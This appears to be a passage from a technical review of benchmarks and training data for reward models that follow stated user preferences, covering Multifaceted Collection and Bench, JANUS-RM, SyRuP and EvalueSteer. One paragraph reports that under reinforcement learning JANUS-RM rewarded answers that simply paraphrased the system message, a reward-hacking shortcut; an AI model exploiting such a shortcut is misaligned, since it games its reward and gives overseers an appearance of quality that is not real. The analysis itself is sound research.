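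Luo and colleagues' method starts from the last layer of a scalar reward model, which computes the score by multiplying the model's internal representation of an answer by a list of weights. A different list scores the same answers differently. They looked at how the representations of preferred and rejected answers differ across a large body of ordinary preference data, and extracted the 100 directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a separate scoring rule, and rules that rank the five examples correctly count for more.

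The table compares a normal single set of weights with the adapted combination, for two reward models.

| Category | Gemma-2B, single | Gemma-2B, adapted | Llama3-8B, single | Llama3-8B, adapted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 78.9% | 68.5% | 81.2% |
| Narrative and storytelling | 66.2% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 94.6% |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 95.3% | 84.6% | 94.5% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 90.7% | 96.4% | 96.9% |
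| Humour and entertainment | 69.0% | 97.5% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| Overall | 71.4% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 93.1% |

These figures are not comparable with the context accuracies above. Within the humour category, presumably every context favours the funnier answer, so a reward model that always prefers jokes would score very well without reading the context. On the full set, opposite contexts limit a fixed ranking to 50% accuracy, but sorting by category removes them. The adapted models also learn what to prefer from examples, whereas RPR was designed to test whether a model can follow a preference stated in a sentence.

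The results still show how the reward models rank answers by default. Both single models already favour the more rigorous answer most of the time, and five examples improve their accuracy little. User-friendliness is the weakest category for both, and Gemma's single model is right on only about half the pairs. A request for a user-friendly answer therefore has to reverse these models' default ranking more often than a request for rigour does. Luo and colleagues also found that the weights that suit scientific rigour correlate negatively with those that suit storytelling (−0.35), so a reward model that favours one more strongly will tend to do worse on the other unless the user's request can change its ranking.

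## Multifaceted Collection and Multifaceted Bench: preferences combined in a system message

Each criterion in RPR describes one feature that an answer should have, but a real system message often combines several preferences, such as a tone, an intended reader and something to avoid. For *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (2024), Lee, Park and colleagues created about 197,000 such messages, mainly to train a language model, Janus, to follow whatever preferences a user wrote down. Developers then wouldn't need a separate model for each set of preferences. Open models did this poorly in early experiments. Lee and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained on few system messages other than generic ones such as "You are a helpful assistant".

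Multifaceted Collection is the training set, and Multifaceted Bench is the test set. In both, each request comes with several system messages, and each message has its own answer. This structure also makes the data useful for testing reward models.

### From 107 values to 196,956 messages

Lee and colleagues started with four dimensions along which people's preferences may differ. They divided these by hand into 18 subdimensions and 107 values, each describing one quality an answer could have.

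| Dimension | Subdimensions | Examples of values |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Formality, clarity, conciseness, vividness, format, tone | Informal; simple language; step-by-step; funny |
| Background knowledge | Basic, novice, intermediate, advanced, expert | Limited experience; at least five years in the field |
| Informativeness | Depth, creativity, efficiency, practicality | Nuanced insights; tailored examples |
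| Harmlessness | Accuracy, morality, trustworthiness | No minor errors; culturally inclusive; admits mistakes |

More than 40 of the values concern tone. Some of these, such as anger, depression and self-pity, come from personality research, and few users would ask for them.

The requests came from five public preference datasets, which contained 1.27 million in total. Lee and colleagues removed duplicates, sampled 100,000 requests and filtered out those that already set a role or a preference, for example by telling the model to answer as if to a five-year-old. This left 65,653 requests, more than a fifth of them from one set of coding questions.

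GPT-4 Turbo then did the writing:

1. It read an instruction and a few hand-written preferences as examples, and invented a new preference set with one preference from each of the four dimensions. It did this three times per instruction.
2. It turned each preference set into a system message. The message had to be a single paragraph that gave the model a role and added no wishes beyond those in the set.
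3. It answered the instruction under each of the three messages.

The result was 196,956 different system messages, almost exactly three per instruction. GPT-4 Turbo could also create new subdimensions, and their number grew from 18 to 6,027.

Lee and colleagues briefly tried having GPT-4 Turbo generate preferences without the four dimensions. In ten samples, the preferences were often more specific to the topic, but some were irrelevant. One asked for nutritional benefits in a maths problem involving apples. Others gave away the solution.

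Nobody has checked the whole collection by hand. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, rated 20,000 of the messages on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave 85.6% of them at least a 4 for coherence and naturalness, but only 68.8% at least a 4 for relevance and specificity.

### A Python function with four wishes

Lee and colleagues illustrate the process with a user who wants help writing a Python function. The function should take two strings and return a true-or-false value that indicates which one is longer. One of the preference sets for this request is:

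| Dimension | Subdimension | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Format | Centre the answer on code |
| Background knowledge | Intermediate | Assume an understanding of basic programming |
| Informativeness | Creativity | Provide variations |
| Harmlessness | Morality | Ensure code ethics |

In the resulting system message, the model is an adept Python mentor who goes straight to coding solutions, writes for people who know the basics, presents several ways to solve a problem and follows a code of ethics. GPT-4 Turbo's answer under this message starts with a function with one line of working code, `return len(str1) > len(str2)`, then offers a longer function that returns a sentence such as "The first string is longer."

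Three of the four preferences visibly affect the answer. The answer puts the code first, provides the variation with a second function, and doesn't explain what a function is. The preference for ethical code has no effect because comparing the lengths of two strings raises no ethical question.

This is true of the harmlessness dimension in general. The style values include opposites, such as formal and informal or concise and lengthy, and a sensible person might want either. But nobody is likely to ask for an answer with severe errors. The preferred and rejected answers will therefore often satisfy the harmlessness preference equally well, so only the other three preferences distinguish them.

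### Pairs that need no judge

Lee and colleagues made training pairs for reward models by swapping answers between messages. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be two system messages for the same request $x$, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for them. The correct rankings are then

$$r(s_1, x, y_1) > r(s_1, x, y_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(s_2, x, y_2) > r(s_2, x, y_1).$$

Three messages and three answers allow six such comparisons, which form three reversed pairs. Lee and colleagues used only one comparison per instruction. They picked one message and labelled its answer as preferred and one of the other two as rejected, which gave about 66,000 training pairs.

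This method is cheap, and it has the advantage that generic quality should favour neither answer on average, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote both, presumably to the same standard. A reward model that ignores the system message can therefore learn almost nothing from the pairs.

The drawback is that no person or model compared the two answers, so the label is right only if the answer to a message suits it better than an answer to a different one. In *Personalized Soups*, the rejected answer often followed an opposite instruction, such as to be long instead of concise. Here it follows a message that is merely different, and the two messages' preferences may overlap. A message that asks for practical examples and one that asks for clear steps could easily lead to answers with both.

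### JANUS-RM

Lee and colleagues used the pairs to train JANUS-RM, a scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters. They started from a version of Janus trained for one epoch on the full collection.

According to the project's code repository, KAIST AI's *Janus* (2024), the first stage of training used 65,000 multifaceted pairs and the second used 66,000 pairs of general helpfulness data. Of the general data, 72% came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot answers, and 14% each came from two other public sets, OASST1 and WebGPT Comparisons.

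Lee and colleagues added the second stage because, when they tried using the reward model in reinforcement learning, it rewarded answers that simply paraphrased the system message. Further training on general data prevented this.

The way the pairs were built probably explains the problem. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answer with the system message in its prompt, and the rejected answer with a different message. The preferred answer will therefore tend to share more words with the system message, and a reward model can get many pairs right just by favouring the answer that repeats more of the message's wording. This shortcut doesn't work on general helpfulness data, which have no such messages.

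In an example from KAIST AI's model card for JANUS-RM, the system message describes a beverage consultant who gives quick, concise recommendations and suggests one or two options. A user asks what to drink when thirsty, and the answer lists four options with a few sentences on each, which seems to break the request for brevity. JANUS-RM scores the answer 3.28, but the model card gives no score for a shorter answer to compare it with.

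Lee and colleagues tested JANUS-RM through best-of-N selection. For each test item, a version of Janus wrote 64 answers, and JANUS-RM chose one. GPT-4 Turbo then graded the chosen answer from 1 to 5.

| Model writing the answers | Without selection | Best of 64 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Janus, trained on a third of the collection | 4.14 | 4.28 |
| The same model after preference training | 4.24 | 4.31 |

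These gains are small for 64 times as much writing, and they are uneven across the five sources of test questions. The first model improved from 4.02 to 4.26 on one source and stayed at 4.41 on another. The second model fell from 4.21 to 4.20 on one source.

The experiment doesn't establish Lee and colleagues' conclusion that reward modelling on their collection can effectively distinguish between different values in responses. All 64 answers responded to the same system message, so JANUS-RM never had to reject an answer that suited someone with different preferences. It could have raised the grades by choosing clearer or more complete answers, a skill it learned in the second training stage. Two controls would help settle the question: best-of-64 with a general reward model, and best-of-64 with JANUS-RM when the system message is missing.

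### How people checked the test set

Multifaceted Bench has 315 requests from five existing benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2.0, FLASK, Koala, MT-Bench and Self-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new system messages for each request, which made 945 items. For each message, it also wrote a reference answer and four scoring rubrics, one for each dimension.

The test set was made to grade models that write answers. An LLM judge reads the model's answer alongside the reference answer and grades it from 1 to 5 on each of four rubrics. The item's score is the average of these grades.

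In a complete item from the code repository, the request gives two observations, that someone took the dog for a walk and that they then realised they shouldn't do so in the rain. The model has to guess what happened in between. The obvious reply is that it started to rain, but the system message calls for an imaginative "Pet Care Narrator" who tells engaging stories, knows how dogs react to rain, explains why things happen and puts the animal's well-being first. The reference answer is four paragraphs long and describes the dog shivering and pulling on its leash to find shelter.

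This message would be of little use for any other request. Lee and colleagues point out that the Python mentor message suits any coding problem, but many of their other messages are closely tied to one request, like the one for the dog story. One message for a question about sunlight and curtains even mentions curtains. Companies normally write a system message before they know what users will ask, so these messages resemble detailed instructions for one task more than typical system messages.

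Nine annotators checked the items, each taking 35 requests. For each system message, they decided whether the reference answer suited both the request and the message, and whether the rubric was adequate. That came to 210 questions in a two-hour session, or a little over a minute for each message with its answer and rubric. The results were mixed:

- 70% of the reference answers were good.
- 23.7% followed the request but not the system message.
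- 6.3% were poor.
- 22.8% of the rubrics were inadequate.

Lee and colleagues removed only 24 items, which left 921. The percentages work out to about 60 poor reference answers and 224 that failed to follow the system message, so most of the flagged answers are still in the test set. Even if all 24 removed items had flagged answers, about 260 of the remaining 921 (28%) would still have one.

An imperfect reference answer is tolerable when grading writers, because the judge also has the rubrics and the flaw affects every writer alike. It is more serious in a ranking test, where the reference answer itself is supposed to rank first.

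### From 921 items to 918 ranking pairs

Pitis and colleagues turned the set into a test of reward models with the same swap that Lee and colleagues had used for training. They paired items that shared a request. In each comparison, one item's system message is the context, its reference answer is the preferred response, and the other item's reference answer is the rejected one. This gave 918 comparisons, about one for each remaining item.

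The last column of the table gives $f = 2A - 1$, an estimate of the share of pairs on which a model follows the message.

| Reward model | No-context accuracy | Context accuracy | Pairs followed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 49.6% | 56.4% | about 13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 56.6% | about 13% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 49.6% | 61.6% | about 23% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.1% | 64.0% | about 28% |
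| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 57.3% | 64.4% | unclear |
| UltraRM (13B) | 50.2% | 65.5% | about 31% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.6% | 67.9% | about 36% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 50.6% | 68.7% | about 37% |
| CARM (7B) | 51.7% | 78.7% | about 57% |

Without the system message, eight of the nine models score close to 50%, so generic quality is almost no help. The exception is Prometheus-2, which starts at 57.3%, so the conversion doesn't fit it. It was the only model that read both answers together instead of scoring each separately, so the order of the answers may have affected its verdicts. The system message raised its accuracy by only 7 points.

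With 918 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for an accuracy of 64% and 1.4 points for 78.7%. GPT-4 Turbo's true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 61% to 67%, which means that it follows the message on between 22% and 34% of pairs. CARM, the reward model that Pitis and colleagues trained on RPR, is clearly ahead of the rest. The order of UltraRM, Mistral RM and Llama 3 70B Instruct could easily be chance. (These margins treat the pairs as independent, which is only roughly true because pairs with the same request share answers.)

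The scoring method also lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score. It gave each answer a whole-number mark from 1 to 10, and Pitis and colleagues broke ties at random. The Llama models rarely tied because their scores were fractional, averaged over the marks each model was likely to give. If GPT-4 Turbo tied on 40% of the pairs, for example, it would get half of those right by chance, and an overall score of 64% would mean 73% accuracy on the remaining pairs. Ties are especially likely when both answers are competent and by the same writer.

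The base Llama 3 models score about 56.5% with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, and size helped only the instruction-tuned versions. Mistral RM, an ordinary scalar reward model with 7 billion parameters, did about as well as the largest Llama judge. The nine models tested here are the same ones that Pitis and colleagues tested on RPR, so these scores are just as dated.

### Why the scores are so low

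Every model with a known RPR result did worse here than on RPR. GPT-4 Turbo followed the stated criterion on about 80% of RPR pairs but followed the system message on only 28% of the pairs here. The drop has at least three possible explanations.

**Several wishes in one message.** It seems natural that four wishes are harder to follow than one. But the rejected answer was written for a message with four different wishes, so each wish is another chance to spot the right answer. Suppose a model notices each wish with probability $p$, picks the right answer if it notices at least one, and otherwise guesses. The share of pairs it follows is then

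$$f = 1 - (1-p)^4.$$

GPT-4 Turbo's 28% corresponds to a $p$ of about 8%. It seems unlikely that a model that follows a single criterion 80% of the time would detect each preference only 8% of the time when there are four, so the number of preferences probably doesn't fully explain the score.

The calculation assumes that every wish favours the preferred answer, which could fail when a message combines several wishes. If the message includes wishes for both brevity and vivid examples, the rejected answer may be briefer and the preferred one more vivid. The message doesn't give the wishes weights, so the result depends on how the reward model weighs them.

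Another experiment by Pitis and colleagues suggests that this lowers accuracy. They replaced the criteria in RPR with paragraph-long profiles of five invented users, and had GPT-4 Turbo decide which answer each user would prefer. On the same answers, CARM's accuracy fell from 98.5% with single criteria to 80.3% with profiles, close to its 78.7% on the multifaceted pairs. Some of the fall is due to less reliable labels, though. Pitis and colleagues kept a profile if GPT-4 Turbo made the same choice at least 80% of the time when the answers swapped places, so some of the labels may depend on the order of the answers.

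**Answers that differ too little**

Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's three answers to the same request using ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.28, so the answers do differ in wording. But two answers can use different words and still suit a system message equally well.

The question about curtains shows how this happens. The user asks which event caused the other, sunlight filling a room or someone opening the curtains. One system message specifies a clear, logical explanation that goes beyond surface-level causes and avoids bias. Another specifies a physics tutor who explains how light travels and makes no assumptions about the user's home. Lee and colleagues print GPT-4's answers for both. The first answer explains in a few sentences that opening the curtains let the light in. The second adds that closed curtains block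 photons. A reader could reasonably decide that the physics answer also suits the first message better because it goes further below the surface, but a ranking test would count that choice as an error.

Lee and colleagues also had models answer the test requests without seeing the system messages, and graded the answers as before. The scores of Janus and GPT-4 Turbo fell only slightly. If an answer written with no system message satisfies the rubrics almost as well, an answer written for a different message may do so too. A good answer already has much of what the messages ask for, such as clarity, relevant examples and accuracy.

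The annotators looked at one reference answer at a time, so people never checked the labels by deciding which of two answers suited a message better. People who did check samples of RPR this way agreed with 97% and 95% of the labels. Pitis and colleagues suggest that the lower scores may come from using data that Lee and colleagues hadn't built for such comparisons.

The annotators' verdicts allow a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose that the label is right only half the time when the preferred answer is one of the 28% they flagged, and always right otherwise. A perfect reward model would then score

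$$0.72 + \frac{0.28}{2} = 0.86.$$

The assumption may be too harsh. An answer that only partly follows its system message can still suit that message better than an answer written for a different one. But some answers that passed the check may be worse than the answers they are compared with.

A further experiment helps to separate the three explanations. Pitis and colleagues trained Mistral RM on several mixtures of data and tested each version on the 918 pairs:

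| Training data | Context accuracy |
|---|---:|
| No further training | 67.9% |
| Preference Collection, with criteria but no reversals | 64.1% |
| RPR and general preference data (CARM) | 78.7% |
| Preference Collection, Multifaceted Collection and general data | 84.7% |
| All of these sets | 86.3% |

Before training on RPR, Mistral RM got 32% of the pairs wrong. The training cut that error by about 11 points, even though RPR has different requests and uses only one criterion at a time. The answers in those pairs evidently differed in a way that the original model could have used but didn't. Training on criteria without reversals didn't help, and may have done slight harm. This contrast supports the idea that a reward model learns to use a stated preference mainly from pairs in which the preference changes which answer is right. Training on RPR also raised the accuracy of a much smaller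 reward model, with 2 billion parameters, from 59.7% to 68.1%, about level with Llama 3 70B Instruct.

Adding Multifaceted Collection and the other data removed another 8 points. This gain is harder to interpret. The model may have learned what a role such as "Python mentor" implies for an answer, which would be useful elsewhere. It may also have learned to reward answers that repeat words from the system message, a shortcut Lee and colleagues found in JANUS-RM. A baseline that counts the words each answer shares with the message would show how well that shortcut alone scores.

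About 14 points of error remained even after training on data from the same source. Pairs with wrong labels, or with answers that suit the system message equally well, could account for most of it, and the remainder is close to what the annotators' verdicts would predict, although the exact match is partly luck. Such pairs therefore probably explain less than half of the errors made by GPT-4 Turbo, which got 36% wrong. Its other errors most likely come from ties and a weak response to the system message.

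### Steering an answer while the model writes it

Kim, Kang and Kim (2026), in *SyRuP*, used about 65,000 pairs from the Multifaceted Collection to train a reward model that guides a language model as it writes. They argue that an ordinary scalar reward model reads the system message, request and answer as one text, so the rest of the text before the answer obscures the system message. Their reward model keeps the system message separate and, at each step, looks up the parts relevant to the request and to the answer so far.

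A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token $v$ a score $\ell(v)$. SyRuP takes the highest-scoring candidates and chooses the one with the largest value of

$$\ell(v) + \lambda_r\, r(v) + \lambda_c\,[\ell(v) - \ell_{\text{neutral}}(v)].$$

Here $r(v)$ is the reward model's estimate of how well the token fits the system message. The term in brackets measures how much higher the language model scores the token with that message than with a neutral message. The constants $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_c$ set the weight of each term.

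On Multifaceted Bench, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, Llama 3.2 3B scored 3.81 out of 5 by itself. Best-of-N selection with a reward model raised this to 3.92, and SyRuP raised it to 4.23. The best-of-N gain of 0.11 is similar to JANUS-RM's, although the judge and the model generating the answers were different.

SyRuP's larger gain doesn't necessarily mean that its reward model ranks answers better. SyRuP can change every token, whereas best-of-N can only choose among finished answers, and the term in brackets needs no reward model. The scores are also grades for written answers, which can't be converted into pairwise accuracy. On IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, SyRuP did about as well as the strongest competing methods without any training for that test, which suggests that it learned more than patterns specific to this dataset.

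### Which wish did the reward model miss?

A wrong ranking on Multifaceted Bench doesn't show what caused it. Suppose a reward model is given the system message for the Python mentor and ranks a slow explanation for beginners too high. It may have failed to account for the request to centre the answer on code, for how much the reader knows, or for the wish for variations. It may also have accounted for all three and still favoured the explanation because of its default ranking. Each case counts as one error, but each would need a different remedy.

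Correct choices are just as hard to interpret, because a reward model that responds only to tone and ignores the preferences about expertise and detail can still get a pair right whenever the two answers differ in tone. An accuracy of 78.7% could therefore come from a moderate response to every dimension, or from a strong response to one or two and none to the others.

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also objects that fixed sets of answer pairs typically give no separate result for each preference dimension. It proposes a benchmark with six tasks, each for a different dimension, and finds that reward models often struggle to capture preferences across several of them.

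Sorting the existing pairs by dimension wouldn't solve the problem, because every message contains a preference from each of the four. The subdimension labels are also unreliable. In samples from the training collection, "Intermediate PHP knowledge" appears under the expert level of background knowledge, and a preference for detailed explanations appears under conciseness.

A cleaner test would change only one of the four preferences in a message, for example from an expert reader to a beginner. If GPT-4 Turbo then wrote an answer for each version, a wrong ranking would point to that preference. A cheaper approach would reuse the existing answers. A judge could grade both answers on each item's four rubrics and keep the pairs that differ clearly on only one. People would have to check the rubrics first, because the annotators found more than a fifth of them inadequate.

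## EvalueSteer: style preferences inside a long user profile

Pairs from Multifaceted Bench differ in several ways at once, so a wrong ranking doesn't show which preference the reward model missed. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varies one style at a time. It also adds a new difficulty by giving the reward model a profile of about 200 statements about the user, only one or two of which matter for any given pair. Stored preferences are similar in practice, since a user writes them once and most are irrelevant to the next question.

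### Survey answers and four style preferences

The statements about beliefs come from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries on religion, family, politics and trust. Researchers often summarise its results on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (prioritising economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (prioritising quality of life and having a say). Ghate and colleagues used ten survey questions to place about 94,000 respondents on these axes. They then identified 18 combinations of values and chose one respondent for each, favouring people who gave varied answers across the survey.

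Each value profile is therefore a real person's set of answers, with the inconsistencies that the simulated users in *Personalized Soups* lack.

The four style preferences are synthetic. Each has two options, and Ghate and colleagues measured how much the two kinds of answer differed.

| Style | Options | Measure | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Verbose or concise | Words per answer | 217.9 and 49.1 |
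| Reading difficulty | High or low | School grade needed to follow the text | 21.9 and 10.8 |
| Confidence | High or low | Rate of hedging words such as "might" | 0.003 and 0.069 |
| Warmth | Warm or cold | Positive sentiment score | 0.971 and 0.701 |

Four two-way choices allow 16 style profiles. Combining each with the 18 value profiles gives 288 users.

Verbosity and reading difficulty overlap in EvalueSteer, although Ghate and colleagues treat the four styles as independent. Their instructions for a verbose answer also ask for more complex sentences, and the verbose answers average 28.2 words per sentence, compared with 12.7 in the concise ones. A reward model that gives higher scores to difficult text will therefore tend to give higher scores to the verbose version too.

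### How 24 questions become 165,888 comparisons

Ghate and colleagues took 24 questions from PRISM, a collection of conversations between real people and language models, and matched each with a survey statement. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each question, one leaning toward the statement and one away from it, without mentioning the survey. Each answer then got two versions for each style dimension, such as a verbose one and a concise one, making 16 answers per question and 384 in all.

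For each question and style, EvalueSteer has four answers, two versions for each of two stances. The benchmark uses all six possible pairs of these answers.

| Number of pairs | What differs | What decides the label |
|---:|---|---|
| 2 | Stance only | The user's stated value |
| 2 | Stance and style | The user's stated value, if the instructions set no priority |
| 2 | Style only | The user's stated style preference |

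In one of the two mixed pairs, the answer with the right stance also has the right style. In the other, the user has to give up one to get the other. The total is then

$$288 \text{ users} \times 24 \text{ questions} \times 4 \text{ styles} \times 6 \text{ pairs} = 165{,}888.$$

This number overstates how much evidence there is, because the benchmark has only 576 distinct pairs of answers, each of which appears with 288 different profiles. Using more profiles makes the test of steering more thorough, but the results still depend on 24 questions, many about contested subjects such as abortion and immigration. Style preferences might be easier or harder to follow in answers about less contested subjects, such as spreadsheets.

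### One item: "Should I believe in God?"

In Ghate and colleagues' sample item, a user whose profile has more than 100 value statements asks whether they should believe in God. According to these statements, the user trusts people they meet for the first time, has confidence in the World Bank, has carried a weapon for security, and would not like immigrants as neighbours but agrees that immigration fills important job vacancies. The statement that determines the correct answer, "God is not important in my life", comes near the end.

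Four style statements follow. This user likes detailed explanations, sophisticated language, a tentative tone and warmth.

Answer A calls belief a personal decision and describes how people who don't consider God important find meaning in relationships, hobbies or secular philosophies. Answer B describes faith as a source of purpose, comfort and moral guidance. Both answers are verbose, so the preference for detail doesn't favor either one. The judge's instructions give values priority over style, and the correct choice is A.

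The item is harder than it looks because other statements in the profile support different answers. The user isn't an active member of a church, which supports A, but also thinks that religion is mainly about following norms and ceremonies. The two answers also aren't direct opposites, since A mentions the comforts of faith and B acknowledges that the choice is personal. Ghate and colleagues note that sometimes an answer labelled misaligned only fits the user's value less well than the other answer.

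### Accuracy with the whole profile

Ghate and colleagues tested four LLM judges and two scalar reward models from the Skywork series. The best model scored 42% without a profile and at most about 75% with the full profile. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%.

A score of 42% is oddly low for a balanced test. The style-only pairs can't easily explain it, because half the users want each version, so a fixed ranking scores 50% on them. If those pairs did score 50%, the value pairs must have averaged about 38%. That could happen if the 18 profiles contain more traditional views than secular ones on these questions, because the models lean toward secular answers when they have no profile. The earlier conversion from accuracy to the share of pairs followed assumes a starting point of 50%, so it doesn't apply here.

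The table shows accuracies for pairs that vary in verbosity, confidence or reading difficulty. In the last column, the judge had to reason step by step before choosing.

| Model | Style statements only | Full profile, no priority | Full profile, values first | Values first, with reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.6% | 66.4% | 67.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.5% | 70.6% | 71.1% | 69.7% |
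| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.6% | 61.3% | 62.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 61.3% | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 58.0% | 57.1% | 56.2% | not applicable |

The other scalar reward model, Skywork-Qwen-3-8B, scored about 62% to 63% with the full profile.

Accuracy was roughly three points lower for warmth than for the other three styles, which were length, difficulty and confidence. For each model and setting, the accuracies for those three styles are within 0.01 points of each other. Separate sets of pairs would rarely agree so closely, so the published breakdown may contain an averaging or reporting error. The breakdown is therefore weak evidence that reward models follow requests about these three styles equally well.

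### Why the 99% figure is partly built in

The drop from 99% to 75% suggests that irrelevant statements lower accuracy considerably, but the 99% comes partly from how Ghate and colleagues selected the data. They gave GPT-4.1, a stronger relative of GPT-4.1 mini, only the relevant value and style statements, and kept the conversations where it chose correctly every time. GPT-4.1 would therefore get a perfect score on the selected conversations even if it had failed on a tenth of the original ones.

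GPT-4.1 isn't one of the six models in the main tests either. A gap between its score with only the relevant statements and GPT-4.1 mini's score with a full profile therefore reflects both the longer profile and the difference between the models. To isolate the effect of profile length, researchers could test all six models with the full profile and with only the relevant statements on the same pairs, none of which the models had helped select.

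The selection does have the advantage that EvalueSteer's pairs have passed at least one test of whether the right answer is recognisable, whereas many errors on Multifaceted Bench may come from pairs where both answers suit the system message. Three annotators from the research team also rated 200 answers and found about 98.6% of the ratings acceptable. Their agreement was lowest on whether an answer expressed the intended value, at 84.4%, and close to 99% on style. The scores with a full profile therefore probably reflect a real weakness, even if 25 points is a poor estimate of its size.

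### Pairs that differ only in style

A third of the comparisons (55,296) pair two answers that take the same stance, so only the stated style can decide between them. This makes them the closest match to the other benchmarks described here, but the published accuracies pool them with the value pairs. Ghate and colleagues still find that scalar reward models handle style preferences better than values, whereas information about values helps the LLM judges more.

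The style-only column in the table is not the accuracy on these pairs. It shows what happens when the reward model receives the four style statements and no values, and it covers all six kinds of pair. Suppose a model followed every style statement perfectly and the labels stayed the same. It would get all the style-only pairs right, but could only guess on pairs that differ in stance alone. On mixed pairs, the version with the right style has the right stance half the time. Its accuracy would be

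$$\frac{1}{3}(1) + \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right) + \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right) = 66.7\%.$$

Gemini's 62.5% is therefore much closer to the maximum than it looks. Llama's 55.3% is still low.

Skywork-Llama-8B scored slightly worse with both value and style statements (57.1%) than with style statements alone (58.0%). The roughly 200 extra sentences about the user seem to have been mostly unhelpful to this reward model. A developer who wants a scalar reward model to respect a request for brevity may get better results by including only that request instead of the whole profile.

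### Reasoning helps with values, not style

Ghate and colleagues also asked the four judges to identify the relevant parts of the profile and compare the answers with them before choosing. This raised GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points and Qwen's by 2 to 4 when the profile included values. In the God example, GPT-4.1 mini picked the faith-affirming answer when it replied immediately. When it reasoned first, it found the statement that God isn't important to the user and chose the other answer.

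Reasoning produced no such gain with the style statements alone. GPT-4.1 mini went from 60.6% to 60.5%, and Gemini from 62.5% to 61.7%. Reasoning may mainly help a judge find the right statement. That requires searching when the profile lists 200 values, but the four style statements are short and already describe the features to look for.

Llama 3.1 8B fell from 61.3% to 55.4% with the full profile and no stated priority. Ghate and colleagues switched off Gemini's built-in thinking and limited its output to 800 tokens, which they suggest may have affected its performance, so its results may understate what reasoning can do.

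### When the stated style and the stated value conflict

Suppose a user is secular and wants short answers, but the choice is between a long secular answer and a short religious one. When the instructions gave neither preference priority, the six models chose the answer that matched the user's style preference more often than the one that matched the user's values, by an average of 32.83 percentage points. If the two shares add up to 100%, that is about 66% for style and 34% for values. The gap was largest for Skywork-Qwen-3-8B, at 46.6 points.

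A default preference for long answers can't produce this result by itself, because half the users want short ones. The gap therefore shows that the style statements affected the rankings more than the value statements did.

One possible reason is that the profile has about 50 times as many value statements as style statements, so the relevant value is harder to find. Ghate and colleagues tested this with shorter profiles of four value statements and four style statements, including at least one value relevant to the question, and the models still favoured style.

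A model might also favour style without treating it as more important, if the style differences are much easier to detect. The verbose answers are more than four times as long as the concise ones, while two opposed stances can be as similar as the answers about God. A fairer comparison would first make the style and stance differences equally easy to detect, for example by choosing pairs on which a model follows each preference equally often when it appears alone.

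EvalueSteer also counts choosing by style as wrong when no priority is stated, though a person might well make the same choice. Pairs in which style and values conflict make up a sixth of all comparisons, so a model that correctly identified every preference in the profile but always resolved conflicts by style would score only 83.3%. Explicit priorities had little effect without reasoning. Telling the judges to put values first raised accuracy by less than one point for GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini.

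### What reward models favour when nothing is stated

To measure the models' default preferences, Ghate and colleagues used the same answers without the profiles and counted how often each model chose one version of a style over the other. In general, the models favoured text that was longer, harder to read and colder. GPT-4.1 mini also clearly favoured confident answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the exception on length and significantly preferred concise answers. Ghate and colleagues attribute this to training for fast, information-dense replies, a plausible but untested explanation.

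A request for a brief answer in plain words therefore goes against the defaults of most of these models, which tend to favor long, scholarly answers.

The warmth result calls for some caution because the warm answers are exaggerated. Ghate and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to make them "extremely warm, positive, and caring". The warm reply about God includes advice to follow "what makes your heart sing and your spirit soar". Many people would prefer the formal version, and a reward model that also prefers it may still rank an ordinary friendly answer above a stiff one.

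Some defaults seem to come from the language model a reward model is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared 10 leading open reward models. Those built on Meta's Llama favoured "agency" (roughly, acting and achieving), while those built on Google's Gemma favoured "communion" (roughly, connection with others). The study didn't measure the four styles in EvalueSteer, but its results suggest that two reward models can begin preference training with different defaults.

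### Do people share these defaults?

A reward model's default style preference isn't a fault if most people share it. EvalueSteer has no human choices to check this against, but Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues collected them for similar features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025): length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer with more of one feature, then rewrite that version to take the feature back out. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, keeps other traces of rewriting from affecting the result. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority verdict counted as the human preference. The researchers then tested four scalar reward models and three LLM judges on these pairs.

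Reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. The preference for structure is stronger but less worrying, because people mostly preferred structured answers too. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, which is worse than chance. Across all features, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

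The finding on jargon fits EvalueSteer's finding on difficult text. A beginner who asks for simple language may have to overcome a default that most people don't share.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to training data. In 2,500 examples from the data behind all four scalar models, annotators had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of cases where only one answer was structured. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Reward models seem to amplify these modest tendencies. On the test pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

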